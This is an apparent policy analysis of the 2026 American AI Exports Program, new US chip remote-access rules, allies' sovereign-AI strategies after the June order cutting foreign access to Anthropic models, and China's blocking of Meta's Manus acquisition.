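While Trump talked about taking shares in AI companies, the Commerce Department was trying to find them foreign customers. Its export programme offers companies introductions, quicker licence reviews and a path to federal loans, and takes no shares in return. In November 2026, on the day it chose the first groups to help, the department also made American chips harder to sell in five countries. The two policies are based on different theories of how technology makes a country powerful.

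### Power from selling and power from withholding

The argument for selling runs roughly as follows:

1. A country that runs its hospitals and tax office on American AI will find it expensive to switch, because its staff, software and data will all depend on it.
2. Its payments help to fund the next American chips and models, and its engineers learn American tools.
3. The US government gains influence over the buyer, because it can attach conditions to further sales or threaten to stop them.
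4. If American companies stay away, Chinese ones such as Huawei will make the sale, and China will gain all this instead.

In 2019 the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman described the third step as "weaponized interdependence". A state with legal power over the hub of a network can watch what passes through it or shut others out, as the United States has done with international bank payments.

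The argument for withholding advanced chips starts from their scarcity. Training a leading model takes an enormous number of them, and American companies design most of the best ones. A chip sold abroad may end up being used by a rival's laboratory, and the seller can't take it back. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, concluded in 2022 that the United States must keep "as large of a lead as possible" in such technologies.

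Which argument is right depends largely on what the buyer could get elsewhere. A refusal may delay a rival by years, unless Huawei can supply something nearly as good, in which case the United States loses the sale and slows nobody down. The case for selling also has a weakness in its third step, because using this kind of influence reduces it. When Commerce shut foreigners out of two Anthropic models in June 2026, it gave every foreign customer a reason to keep a second supplier.

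A government could follow both theories by selling to friendly countries and refusing to sell to rivals. That was easier when people used computers where they were installed. Now a company in Shanghai can use a data center in Malaysia without any chips entering China.

### How a group of companies gets chosen

Trump signed Executive Order 14320 on 23 July 2025. According to CyberScoop, the order aims to have "American AI technologies, standards, and governance models" adopted worldwide and to secure continued American dominance. It gave the Commerce Department 90 days to set up a programme, and the department launched it on the last day. The department then asked the public for advice on almost every part of the design, including who should belong to a group and which foreign markets mattered, with comments due by 28 November 2025 (Federal Register, 2025).

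The International Trade Administration published the rules in April 2026 in *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia*. A "pre-set" consortium is a standing team of companies, organized by one of them, the anchor member. It must offer what the program calls a full-stack package, with five layers: hardware, data systems, models, security and finished applications. A bank abroad could in theory buy everything it needs from one team.

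The programme is stricter about origin than the government's own buying rules are likely to be. According to a summary by the Global Public Policy Institute in Berlin, cited in Infobae's *Estados Unidos nombrará “campeones nacionales” de la IA* (2026), at least 51 percent of the hardware by value had to be made in the United States, and the models had to come from companies with majority American ownership. The hardware requirement is hard to meet if the Commerce Department applies it literally, because Nvidia has depended heavily on factories in Taiwan. The programme also excludes Chinese companies and technology, according to Simpson Thacher's memo *Commerce Department Invites Proposals for American AI Exports Program* (2026). Groups may not use Chinese open-weight models such as DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen, even on American machines.

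An application that meets these conditions can still fail. Mondaq's *Commerce Calls for Proposals for American AI Exports Program* lists four grounds for the decision: compliance with the rules, potential to advance the order's goals, national security, and cybersecurity design. GPPi objected that the rules set out no clear scoring system, so the choice would rest largely on Commerce's discretion. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick decides after consulting other agencies. He chose 33 of the 78 applications. The chosen groups have only 19 anchor companies, by The Free Press Journal's count, because several companies lead more than one group.

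American commercial diplomats offer the chosen packages to foreign buyers as a "menu". The groups get introductions to foreign officials as well as faster reviews and financing referrals. Infobae notes that each sale still needs its own authorization.

According to Stan, buyers of Salesforce's package would get data tools from Informatica and AI agents that use models from Salesforce and other companies, all running on Salesforce's cloud system on US infrastructure. Salesforce did not name a foreign customer when it announced its selection. It already supports government work in more than 30 countries, so it may be hard to tell whether the programme led to any new contract.

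Smaller exporters have had an easier way into the programme since 30 November, when Commerce began accepting "on-demand" groups. Each group forms around one identified deal and needs to supply only the layers that deal requires. This probably suits buyers better, since a ministry that already has servers may want only a model and someone to install it.

### What anyone has bought or financed

Financing for a large sale would come from elsewhere in the government. The Export-Import Bank lends to foreign customers of American exporters and guarantees loans that private banks make to them. In May 2026 it launched ExportAI, its financing offer for AI sales. The offer builds on a 2019 mandate from Congress, which told the bank to compete with Chinese state lending in a list of advanced fields that includes AI and set a goal of using a fifth of the bank's lending authority for this purpose.

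A financing offer commits no money until the bank approves a loan to a particular buyer. The loans would also carry an unusual risk because AI chips may be outdated within a few years, whereas a power station can earn money for decades and so repay a long loan. A borrower could still be paying for chips that have lost most of their value, and if it stopped paying, American taxpayers would bear the loss. The 2019 law renewed the bank's charter only until the end of 2026, so new lending after that depends on a further renewal.

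The biggest recent agreement is with Qatar. *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (U.S. Department of Commerce, 23 November 2026) records a promise to authorize exports of up to 300,000 advanced chips through 2028, which the department values at tens of billions of dollars. Up to 100,000 are for QAI, Qatar's national AI company, and up to 200,000 are for data centers in Qatar that American companies operate. The agreement sets rules on physical security, remote access and customer checks, which the Bureau of Industry and Security will monitor.

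This is a ceiling on sales, and the announcement does not mention any order, payment or link to the export programme. Commerce made similar agreements in the Gulf before it had chosen any groups for the programme. In November 2025 it authorized the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips for each of two state-backed companies, G42 in the United Arab Emirates and Humain in Saudi Arabia. Gulf buyers have needed licences for advanced chips since 2023, so their governments had a strong reason to negotiate with Washington whether or not the programme existed.

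The Qatari terms combine the two theories. Qatar would get the buildings, the electricity demand and some of the computing power, but American companies would run two-thirds of the chips and could be told to switch off a customer.

Companies have announced large AI projects ahead of demand before. *America's AI Exports Program*, a paper by the think tank Institute for Progress, gives the example of a one-gigawatt data center in Kenya, planned by Microsoft and G42, which has reportedly stalled. It recommends that Commerce look for evidence of lasting demand when it reviews proposals, and that American companies offer smaller packages where they fit. As of early December, less than three weeks had passed since Commerce chose its first groups, so the lack of a well-documented sale from the menu is not yet strong evidence about whether the programme works.

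### The November rule on remote access

On 16 November, the same day as the selections, BIS issued an interim rule against renting computing power to Chinese companies from third countries. Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, calls it the first policy response to a scandal at Nvidia. Jensen Huang had resigned as the company's chief executive the week before, after scrutiny of his ties to a Chinese executive who once led Megaspeed International. According to the Associated Press' *Trump Administration Moves to Block China from Indirect Access* (2026), Singapore-based Megaspeed provides Chinese companies with computing power from data centers in Southeast Asia and is suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. The scandal may explain the rule's timing better than its content, since The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*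 (2026) describes the rule as long awaited.

The rule works partly by the customer's nationality and partly by the chips' destination.

| Where it applies | What needs a licence | Main exception |
|---|---|---|
| Data centers anywhere in the world | Supplying advanced chips to a center that gives a company based in Macau, China or another listed country more than a set amount of computing power | Computing used only for commercial recommender systems, such as a shop's product suggestions |
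| Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Brazil | Sending specified advanced chips there at all | Buyers with headquarters in the United States, if they file monthly reports |

The listed countries are the 22 in BIS's Country Group D:5, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). A company also counts if its ultimate parent is headquartered in one of them, as with a Singapore subsidiary of a Beijing firm. The limit is 12 million points of "total processing performance", which combines a chip's speed with the precision of its arithmetic. About 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips would reach it.

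BIS can also regulate chips that left the United States years ago. If a foreign data center starts renting more than the limit to a Chinese company, its operator needs authorization for chips it already has. Centers that were renting above the limit before the rule appeared must get a licence within 90 days of its effective date, or by mid-February 2027 if the rule is published on 19 November as planned. Exporters must be able to show that the data center checks who owns its customers.

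The limit seems likely to leave a gap. It applies to one data center or to several that share their work, so a Chinese company might rent 700 chips from each of several unconnected operators. Those chips would be of little use for training a frontier model, which needs many thousands of chips working closely together, but they could be quite useful for running a finished model for customers.

The rule fits awkwardly with the same department's policy on chip sales to China. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of refusing certain sales with case-by-case review, and the government takes a cut of some of those sales. A Chinese company might therefore get permission to buy H200s for Shanghai while its supplier in Malaysia needs a licence to rent it the same chips. The two policies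 are consistent if Washington mainly wants to license every route to the chips, although that is a weaker aim than keeping them out of Chinese hands. The government is also divided. The rule's text attributes it to the Treasury and the National Security Council, and the Wall Street Journal had reported that Lutnick was reluctant to anger Beijing during trade talks.

The rule makes a place on the export programme's menu more valuable. For example, a Malaysian hospital group may want a package that runs on 1,000 H200 chips of its own. Its supplier has needed a licence since November, and a consortium chosen for the programme gets priority in the review. If the hospitals instead rent capacity from an American cloud company in Malaysia, that company can bring the chips in without a licence. Either way, the buyer's easiest route keeps an American company closely involved, as supporters of selling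 American AI abroad want.

### Open weights and the Chinese share of use

Open-weight models may achieve only some of the aims of selling AI abroad. A foreign company that downloads an American open-weight model may learn American tools and build on them for years, but Washington cannot cut off its access, and the developer may earn nothing. China's open-weight models have become the main alternative to American offerings because anyone can download them free.

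The most quoted evidence of the rise of Chinese open-weight models is a study that OpenRouter and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz published in December 2025. OpenRouter passes developers' requests on to models from many companies, and the study drew on more than 100 trillion tokens of this traffic. The Chinese models' share of weekly tokens rose from as little as 1.2 percent in late 2024 to nearly 30 percent in some weeks of 2025. Their average over the year, about 13 percent, is fairer to compare with other models' shares than their highest weekly figures.

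These numbers show that many developers who can choose freely choose Chinese models, but they do not measure the Chinese share of AI use worldwide. Developers who shop around for price are more likely to use OpenRouter than a bank with a contract for one company's model is, and the study leaves out everyone typing into ChatGPT. More than half of the open-weight tokens went to role-play, where a cheap and permissive model does well, so they are weak evidence about business or government use. However, the study also leaves out companies that run Chinese models on their own machines, and being able to do so is one of the main reasons to want open weights.

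A second measure, from researchers at MIT and the model-sharing site Hugging Face, put Chinese developers at about 17 percent of downloads in the year to August 2025, just ahead of American developers at about 16. Downloads are an even less reliable guide to use, because automated software may fetch the same model thousands of times, while a company may fetch it once and serve a million people. The two studies agree on the direction, and the rise is probably real, but neither supports a precise market share, and both describe 2025. A Chinese model can also run on Nvidia chips in an American data center, in which case its use also brings sales to American companies.

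American companies defended open weights in terms of the national interest in a joint letter of 24 July 2026, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). The signatories look beyond exports and say that the country's leadership will depend on AI spreading into every sector, not on one frontier model. They argue that open weights let a factory or a university use AI without paying frontier prices, and let customers keep control of their data and avoid dependence on a single supplier. They accept that nobody can recall weights after their release, but argue that defenders against cyberattacks need capable models too. They ask for more computing power for start-ups and researchers, shared datasets and tools, and no "premature restrictions".

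The letter supports a different kind of American power from the one the export programme seeks. The companies praise open weights because they let customers leave, while the case for selling American AI abroad starts from the premise that customers can't easily leave. The benefits the letter describes for customers would also be the same if the model were Chinese. The letter never names China, and says only that restrictions might drive innovation overseas.

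The signatories have commercial reasons as well. Nvidia sells chips to whoever runs a model, and Microsoft and Amazon rent out the servers. Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI, also signed. So did foreign companies such as France's Mistral, Germany's Siemens and the computer maker Lenovo, which began in Beijing. "American" in the letter's title therefore describes the policy they want more than the group. Anthropic, which sells access to closed models, is not on the list. The signatories also ask officials not to confuse ordinary distillation with the misuse Anthropic has complained about.

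### The champions list and Anthropic's place on it

In mid-November the Wall Street Journal, citing unnamed sources, reported that the administration would name more than two dozen AI "national champions", including Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. Lutnick was expected to announce them within a week. Infobae reported that Reuters could not confirm the story. Three days after Commerce published the 33 groups, Stan still described the champions as companies "reportedly set to be named". No separate list of "national champions" appears to have come out by early December.

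The two lists may be the same. The benefits reported for champions match those of the export programme, and Hindustan Times attributes them to the programme's website. The 19 anchor companies in the published groups are too few to account for all the champions, but the groups' other members could easily bring the total above two dozen. IT之家, however, presents the champions as an additional plan alongside the 33 groups. No list of champions has been published, so Anthropic's inclusion rests on a newspaper report.

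If the report is right, the Commerce Department would promote Anthropic abroad even though the Defense Department has excluded the company as a supply chain risk. Commerce would also be reversing its own policy, five months after it barred all foreigners from using Anthropic's newest models.

The government's best explanation for the two decisions is that the buyers have different needs. The Defense Department needs a supplier that will accept any lawful military use, and Anthropic won't. A foreign bank or health service has no such need, and may even prefer a supplier with published limits. The D.C. Circuit's ruling supports this explanation, because the judges upheld the exclusion without finding that Anthropic meant any harm. There is also a commercial reason to include Anthropic, since a menu of American AI without one of the leading American models would be easier for Chinese competitors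 to beat. Commerce can say that the June order concerned a particular fault in two models, which Anthropic has since addressed.

The explanation works less well for foreign governments that want AI for their own armed forces or police. If the Defense Department has reason to fear a change in Claude's behavior at a critical moment, so does a foreign ministry, which is usually less able to test each version. Under the programme's national security criterion, Commerce ought to consider that risk before recommending the company. Trump's February order also covered civilian agencies with no military work, so until Judge Lin blocked it, the administration was treating Anthropic as unsuitable for more than one kind of customer.

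Nvidia is in a similar position. On the weekend of the champions report, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave its board and outside lawyers 10 days to explain how the company had complied with chip export rules, according to Bloomberg, as relayed by Infobae. The administration seems willing to promote a company abroad while another department investigates or punishes it at home. The companies can't rely on promotion to protect them, though they may accept it anyway for the quicker licences.

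## How other governments respond to American control

An American company in a dispute with the US government can negotiate or sue, as Anthropic did. Its foreign customers can do much less, because a government they don't elect makes the decision. The June 2026 export order showed how quickly such a decision can take effect.

### What happens to a foreign user

Suppose a hospital in Lyon summarizes patients' notes with a tool from a French software firm, and the tool sends each note to an American frontier model in a Frankfurt data center. The Commerce Department then sends the model's developer a letter saying that it needs a license to serve foreigners. The developer faces criminal penalties if it ignores the letter, so it stops answering the tool's requests. Running the model in Frankfurt doesn't help, because the order binds the developer wherever its servers are.

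The hospital's contract is with the French firm, not the developer, and the firm will probably rely on a clause excusing it from events outside its control. The developer can apply to Commerce for a licence, but the hospital cannot, because it is not the exporter. The French government can protest, though trade agreements generally let a country restrict trade to protect its essential security interests. The hospital is left with whatever back-up it arranged beforehand.

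How exposed it is depends on which parts of the service are American:

- Model: Washington can end access through an API in an evening. If the hospital or its supplier has downloaded the weights, that copy keeps working, though the next version may never arrive.
- Operator, the company that runs the model: An American cloud company must obey US orders in Frankfurt as well as in Virginia. A 2018 US law can also make it hand over data that it stores abroad.
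- Data center: A building in Germany is subject to German law, so American influence comes mainly through the operator and the chips.
- Chips: Installed chips go on working if Washington refuses further sales, but they age. The November 2026 rule also lets BIS regulate some uses of chips that are already abroad.

The order did little practical damage in June. It named only two models, both three days old, so few hospitals or banks can have depended on them yet, and older Claude models and competitors' models stayed available. Buyers worried more about the precedent. The research firm Gartner said it was the first time a government had blocked a model customers were already using, and probably not the last, according to Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown*.

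### What allies lost in June

The order made no exception for close allies. The News International's *Why did Trump just cut allied nations off from Anthropic AI?* (2026) lists Canada, France, Germany, the United Kingdom, Japan and Italy among the countries the order cut off, despite their intelligence-sharing agreements with Washington. The European Union had spent weeks negotiating for access to Mythos. Anthropic offered it access in early June, and the order ended that offer days later, according to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026).

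Foreign AI safety institutes and cyber defenders were also affected. The institutes, such as Britain's AI Security Institute, are public bodies that test models for dangerous abilities. An institute without access to a model has to rely on what the developer or the US government tells it. Chatham House argues that this weakens the shared evidence countries would need in a crisis, such as a financial crash caused partly by AI.

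A few government evaluators add very little to the risk of a leak. The US government could argue that every extra user makes a leak more likely, and outsiders had already got into Mythos in April. But when Commerce eased the order on 26 June, it approved more than 100 American companies and agencies for Mythos 5 and no foreign ones, which is hard to explain by the number of users alone.

Two days after the order, Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, blamed overreliance on certain models and said it was "never a good idea to have one option". The White House answered that it was balancing innovation against security concerns that also affect allies. Trump was blunter in an interview quoted in Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice*, saying the United States was leading everybody "by a lot" and Europe was losing its way entrepreneurially.

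Other governments mostly asked to take part in the process. Omran Sharaf, an assistant foreign minister of the United Arab Emirates, wanted trusted partners to help set the controls rather than have them imposed. At the G7, the group of large industrial democracies, there were attempts to negotiate a "trusted partners" scheme for access to the strongest models. Such a scheme would help its members, but Chatham House expects it to make other countries more afraid of falling behind in cybersecurity.

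By early July, Anthropic was working with the administration on its earlier plan to give 150 more organizations in more than 15 countries access to Mythos. Thomas Regnier, a spokesman for the European Commission, said that the EU looked forward to intensifying its talks with Anthropic and that it had OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber in the meantime. The Commerce Department kept the power to withdraw access again.

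### Why Europe signed Pax Silica anyway

While the order was still in force, the EU joined Pax Silica, a US-led initiative to secure the supply of chips, minerals and other things AI needs. The United States started it in December 2025 with Britain, Japan, South Korea, Israel, Singapore and Australia. XYZ's *UE podpisała deklarację w sprawie przystąpienia do amerykańskiej inicjatywy Pax Silica*, a Polish news agency report, says a senior Commission official signed on Tuesday (23 June), alongside Germany, the Netherlands and Greece. Corriere Comunicazioni's *Pax Silica, la mossa Ue sui chip* gives the date as 25 June, the day the initiative's summit opened in Washington.

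Jacob Helberg, the State Department official behind the initiative, presents it as an alternative to projects such as the United Nations' Global Digital Compact, which emphasizes "digital sovereignty". He thinks that idea can lead countries to spend money on duplicate, inefficient systems. Duplicate systems do cost money, but a government that had lost access to two models 11 days earlier had an obvious reason to pay for its own.

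infoLibre's *La Unión Europea se une a la Pax Silica*, a Spanish translation of an article from the French site Mediapart, describes the signature as a step towards vassalage. It quotes Benjamin Bürbaumer, a political scientist in Bordeaux, who sees an American attempt to secure the whole AI business, from raw materials to paying customers. The charge goes too far if it rests on the text, since the declaration is not binding. The same fact counts against the EU's bargain, however, because a non-binding declaration gives no signatory a right to an American model. Britain and Japan had been members from the start, and the June order cut them off too.

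Europe still had a reason to sign, because it needs chips and minerals regardless of its access to Claude, and the Commission says EU laws are not up for negotiation. A.J. Bhadelia, who handles government affairs at the Canadian AI developer Cohere, told Axios that governments are deciding to work with the American system where they can and "build around what we can't".

### Four national answers

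Many governments are responding to American control by building what they call sovereign AI, meaning AI capability that no foreign government can withdraw. Their programmes differ mainly in which layer of the AI stack they try to own.

The European Union relies mostly on regulation, public money and a home market for European suppliers. On 3 June, nine days before the export order, the Commission presented a Technological Sovereignty Package, which includes a second Chips Act, a Cloud and AI Development Act and a strategy for open-source software. The Commission had earlier announced a €20 billion fund for very large AI data centers, each with around 100,000 advanced chips.

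Mistral, a French developer, is the EU's best-known candidate for a home-grown model supplier. In September 2025 ASML, the Dutch company that makes the machines for printing advanced chips, invested €1.3 billion in Mistral for a stake of about 11 percent. The investment was private, but it kept a large stake in Europe. A French ministry can run a Mistral model in a French data center, and Washington would then control only the supply of chips, most of them Nvidia's. If the ministry buys the same model through Microsoft's cloud, it depends on an American operator again.

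Europe also has some leverage through ASML, because every leading chip factory needs the company's machines. The United States shares that leverage, because the machines contain American parts and so fall partly under US export rules.

The United Kingdom has a smaller fund but more expertise. Its Sovereign AI Unit has up to £500 million, less than 1 percent of what Anthropic raised when it listed its shares. Isambard-AI, a public supercomputer in Bristol, has about 5,400 Nvidia chips. Britain's strongest AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, belongs to an American company, so the government would still rely on American firms for a frontier model.

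Britain's more unusual asset is the AI Security Institute, whose staff are skilled enough that American developers let them test models before release. Britain learns about the models early, and has some influence if a developer fixes what the institute finds. But this access comes from voluntary agreements, which the companies can't honor if the US Commerce Department forbids it.

India is building a model from scratch. Its IndiaAI Mission has a budget of about 10,400 crore rupees (roughly $1.2 billion), and in 2025 it chose the Bengaluru start-up Sarvam AI to develop a national model, with access to 4,096 Nvidia H100 chips. The government has reportedly sought a stake in Sarvam as part of its support. Depending on the votes attached, a stake could help India stop a foreign company from buying Sarvam, but it would not help Sarvam obtain chips. The developer, model and data centers would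 be Indian, but the next training run would depend on Nvidia and so on American licenses.

The Gulf states have bought stakes in the American companies. Abu Dhabi's MGX and Qatar's sovereign wealth fund have invested in frontier developers, and Saudi Arabia's Humain put $3 billion into xAI early in 2026. These stakes gain value if the companies grow, but they give the investors little control. A shareholder can't instruct a company to break export law, and US national security reviewers can limit a foreign investor's access to sensitive technical information. Gulf funds already held shares in Anthropic when the June order cut off every foreigner, and Sharaf was still asking to be included in the process weeks later.

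The Gulf states probably get more influence from supplying cheap energy, land and money for data centers than from their shares. But American companies are to run about two-thirds of the chips in Qatar's November agreement.

| Government | Main instrument | Chips | Data centers | Model | Operator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Union, using Mistral | Industrial laws, public funds, home-grown supplier | American | European | European | European, unless the customer uses an American cloud |
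| United Kingdom | £500 million unit, public computing, safety testing | American | British or foreign | Mostly American at the frontier | Mixed |
| India, using Sarvam | Subsidized computing, reported stake | American | Indian | Indian | Indian |
| Gulf states | Shares in US laboratories, large chip purchases | American | Local | Mostly American at the frontier | American for much of the new capacity |

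Every programme in the table still depends on American chips, and Huawei is not an easy alternative. In May 2025 BIS warned that using Huawei's most advanced AI chips could break US export rules even outside the United States. A European model on Nvidia chips would have kept running through June, which is a gain, but Washington could still limit how fast its successor improves by restricting chip exports.

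### How China keeps Chinese AI companies Chinese

China has the opposite problem, since it wants to stop its own companies from becoming American. Its best-known case concerns Manus, an AI agent that carries out tasks on a computer with little supervision. Mondaq's *Manus案的监管逻辑与AI企业跨境资本运作的合规路径*, a Chinese legal analysis, sets out the sequence:

- March 2025: A Beijing company, Butterfly Effect, launches Manus. The waiting list passes 2.6 million people by the end of the month.
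- April 2025: The American investment firm Benchmark leads a $75 million investment.
- June 2025: Manus moves its headquarters to Singapore, then cuts most of its staff in China and stops serving Chinese users.
- 29 December 2025: Meta announces that it is buying the company.
- 8 January 2026: China's commerce ministry says it will examine whether the purchase complies with Chinese rules on export control, technology trade and investment abroad.
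- 27 April 2026: The National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, prohibits the purchase and orders the parties to restore the earlier position.
- 11 August 2026: Manus announces that it will soon operate independently again.

The purchase was between a Singapore company and an American one, so on paper it took place outside China. Chinese regulators held that, because of where the technology, data and core team came from, a change of registration could not remove them from Chinese law. They blocked the purchase under a foreign investment review procedure in force since 2021, the first time they had publicly used it to stop an AI takeover.

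China blocked Meta's $2 billion acquisition of the AI startup Manus, which had built its agent partly on other companies' models, including Anthropic's Claude. The state was claiming the people, the software around the models and the experience of running them, rather than a frontier model. In March 2026 the authorities also barred two of the founders from leaving the country, according to The Decoder's *China blocks Meta's $2 billion acquisition of AI startup Manus*.

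Manus's founders and investors bought the company back from Meta, according to an AFP account in Exame's *Sob pressão de Pequim, IA Manus se separa da Meta* (2026). Meta had to return the company's assets and intellectual property and give up access to its data. Before the buyback, someone briefed on the April decision had told the Financial Times that a completed deal was hard to undo, and that the order was mostly a warning and a bargaining chip before a summit between Trump and Xi.

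Manus continued to attract investors after the state's claim. On 8 October it announced that it had raised more than $500 million, led by the Chinese firms Boyu Capital and IDG Capital. Press reports put its value at about $4 billion, twice Meta's price, though Manus confirmed no figure. Its two founders had appeared at a product launch in Singapore the month before, according to Boursorama's *La start-up d'IA Manus lève plus de 500 millions de dollars*. Manus also said it was forming teams to develop products for the Chinese market, which it had left in 2025. China therefore regained some of the business as well as preventing Meta from owning the company.

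The second case concerns staff at companies that nobody was trying to buy. In May 2026 Bloomberg reported that leading AI specialists at private firms such as Alibaba and DeepSeek needed official approval to travel abroad, in an article that The Straits Times reprinted as *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*. The authorities chose people for their importance to the country, not only their rank. According to the Ukrainian site InternetUA, Bloomberg added in September that some executives' spouses and children also needed approval, even for short trips. Both reports rest on unnamed sources, and the industry ministry did not answer Bloomberg's request for comment in May.

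China has since written much of this approach into general rules. A regulation in force since 1 July 2026 treats sending technicians abroad, or training people there, as a possible transfer of technology that needs a licence. This is close to a mirror image of the American deemed-export rule, which covers foreigners who learn about technology inside the United States. A second regulation lets the government stop citizens from leaving if they have broken technology export rules and may endanger China's industrial or technological security. It took effect on 15 September, according to The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026).

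China influences its AI companies without taking legal ownership of them, an approach that the Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* calls "state steering". Beijing can already use data rules, model registration, state purchasing and the allocation of computing power to influence a company, so seizing it would add little and might drive away the engineers who make it valuable. Travel controls could also drive engineers away, because those who expect to lose the freedom to travel once they become important have a reason to leave early.

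### How the two governments compare on law and openness

The United States and China review foreign takeovers in fairly similar ways. Chinese law makes security review decisions final, and US law bars courts from reviewing a president's decision to block a foreign purchase. But an American appeals court held in 2014 that the buyer must first see the unclassified evidence and have a chance to respond. China offers no comparable protection that a court will enforce.

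China was more open than the United States in that its planning agency published its decision on Manus and named the rules it had used, though it gave little reasoning. The Commerce Department sent its June letter to Anthropic privately, and the public could read it only after Bloomberg obtained a copy. The White House has also kept its release framework secret.

The larger difference is that American companies can challenge the government's decisions afterwards. Anthropic sued over its exclusion from defense work, criticized the government publicly and won one of its two cases, and the judges published their reasons. Members of both parties questioned Commerce about the export order. A Chinese founder who can't leave the country has no realistic prospect of any of that. Washington also has no general power to keep an American AI researcher from taking a job in Paris, although the researcher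 can't take controlled technology along. These protections work slowly, and Anthropic lost 18 days of sales before any court could have ruled, but they still limit what officials can do.

### Whether allies are actually switching

The Cairo Review argues that every expansion of Washington's discretion over releases makes open models more attractive, especially Chinese ones. Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment, a research organization, partly agrees. He told Axios that Chinese models would be an attractive backup for some purposes, since users can run open ones with relatively little risk. But he thought no country, including China, was close enough to the United States in data centers or chip production to make the administration reconsider.

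So far there is more evidence that governments are hedging against dependence on American models than that they are switching away from them. After losing access to Mythos, the EU used another American company's model and kept negotiating for Mythos. Carney wanted more than one option, which a country can get partly by buying from a second American supplier. The order did not cause Europe's sovereignty package or the rise of Chinese open models shown in the 2025 figures, since both came before it.

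French and German intelligence agencies now work with European AI companies, according to The News International. This is the closest any ally has come to switching away from American suppliers. But intelligence services had reasons to prefer local suppliers long before June, so the partnerships alone don't show that the order caused them. Stronger evidence would be canceled contracts, or a lasting fall in allied countries' use of American models after 12 June without a similar fall among American users.

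A back-up model may not appear in sales figures. A bank that tests a Chinese or French model and keeps it ready will go on paying its American supplier until it needs the alternative. In the meantime, the bank could bargain harder and would have less to fear from an American threat.

Switching also suits some users better than others. In January 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, put China about six months behind the American frontier. A hospital that uses a model to summarize notes can accept that gap. A team defending a power grid can't accept it as easily if attackers may have the newest model. Losing Mythos mattered most to cyber defenders, who also have the fewest alternatives.

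A ministry that chose Chinese open weights would be safe from a sudden cut-off, but it would still depend on someone else to release newer versions. Chinese developers do this now, but Beijing already restricts exports of some AI technology and travel by the people who build it, and it could also stop developers from releasing their best weights.
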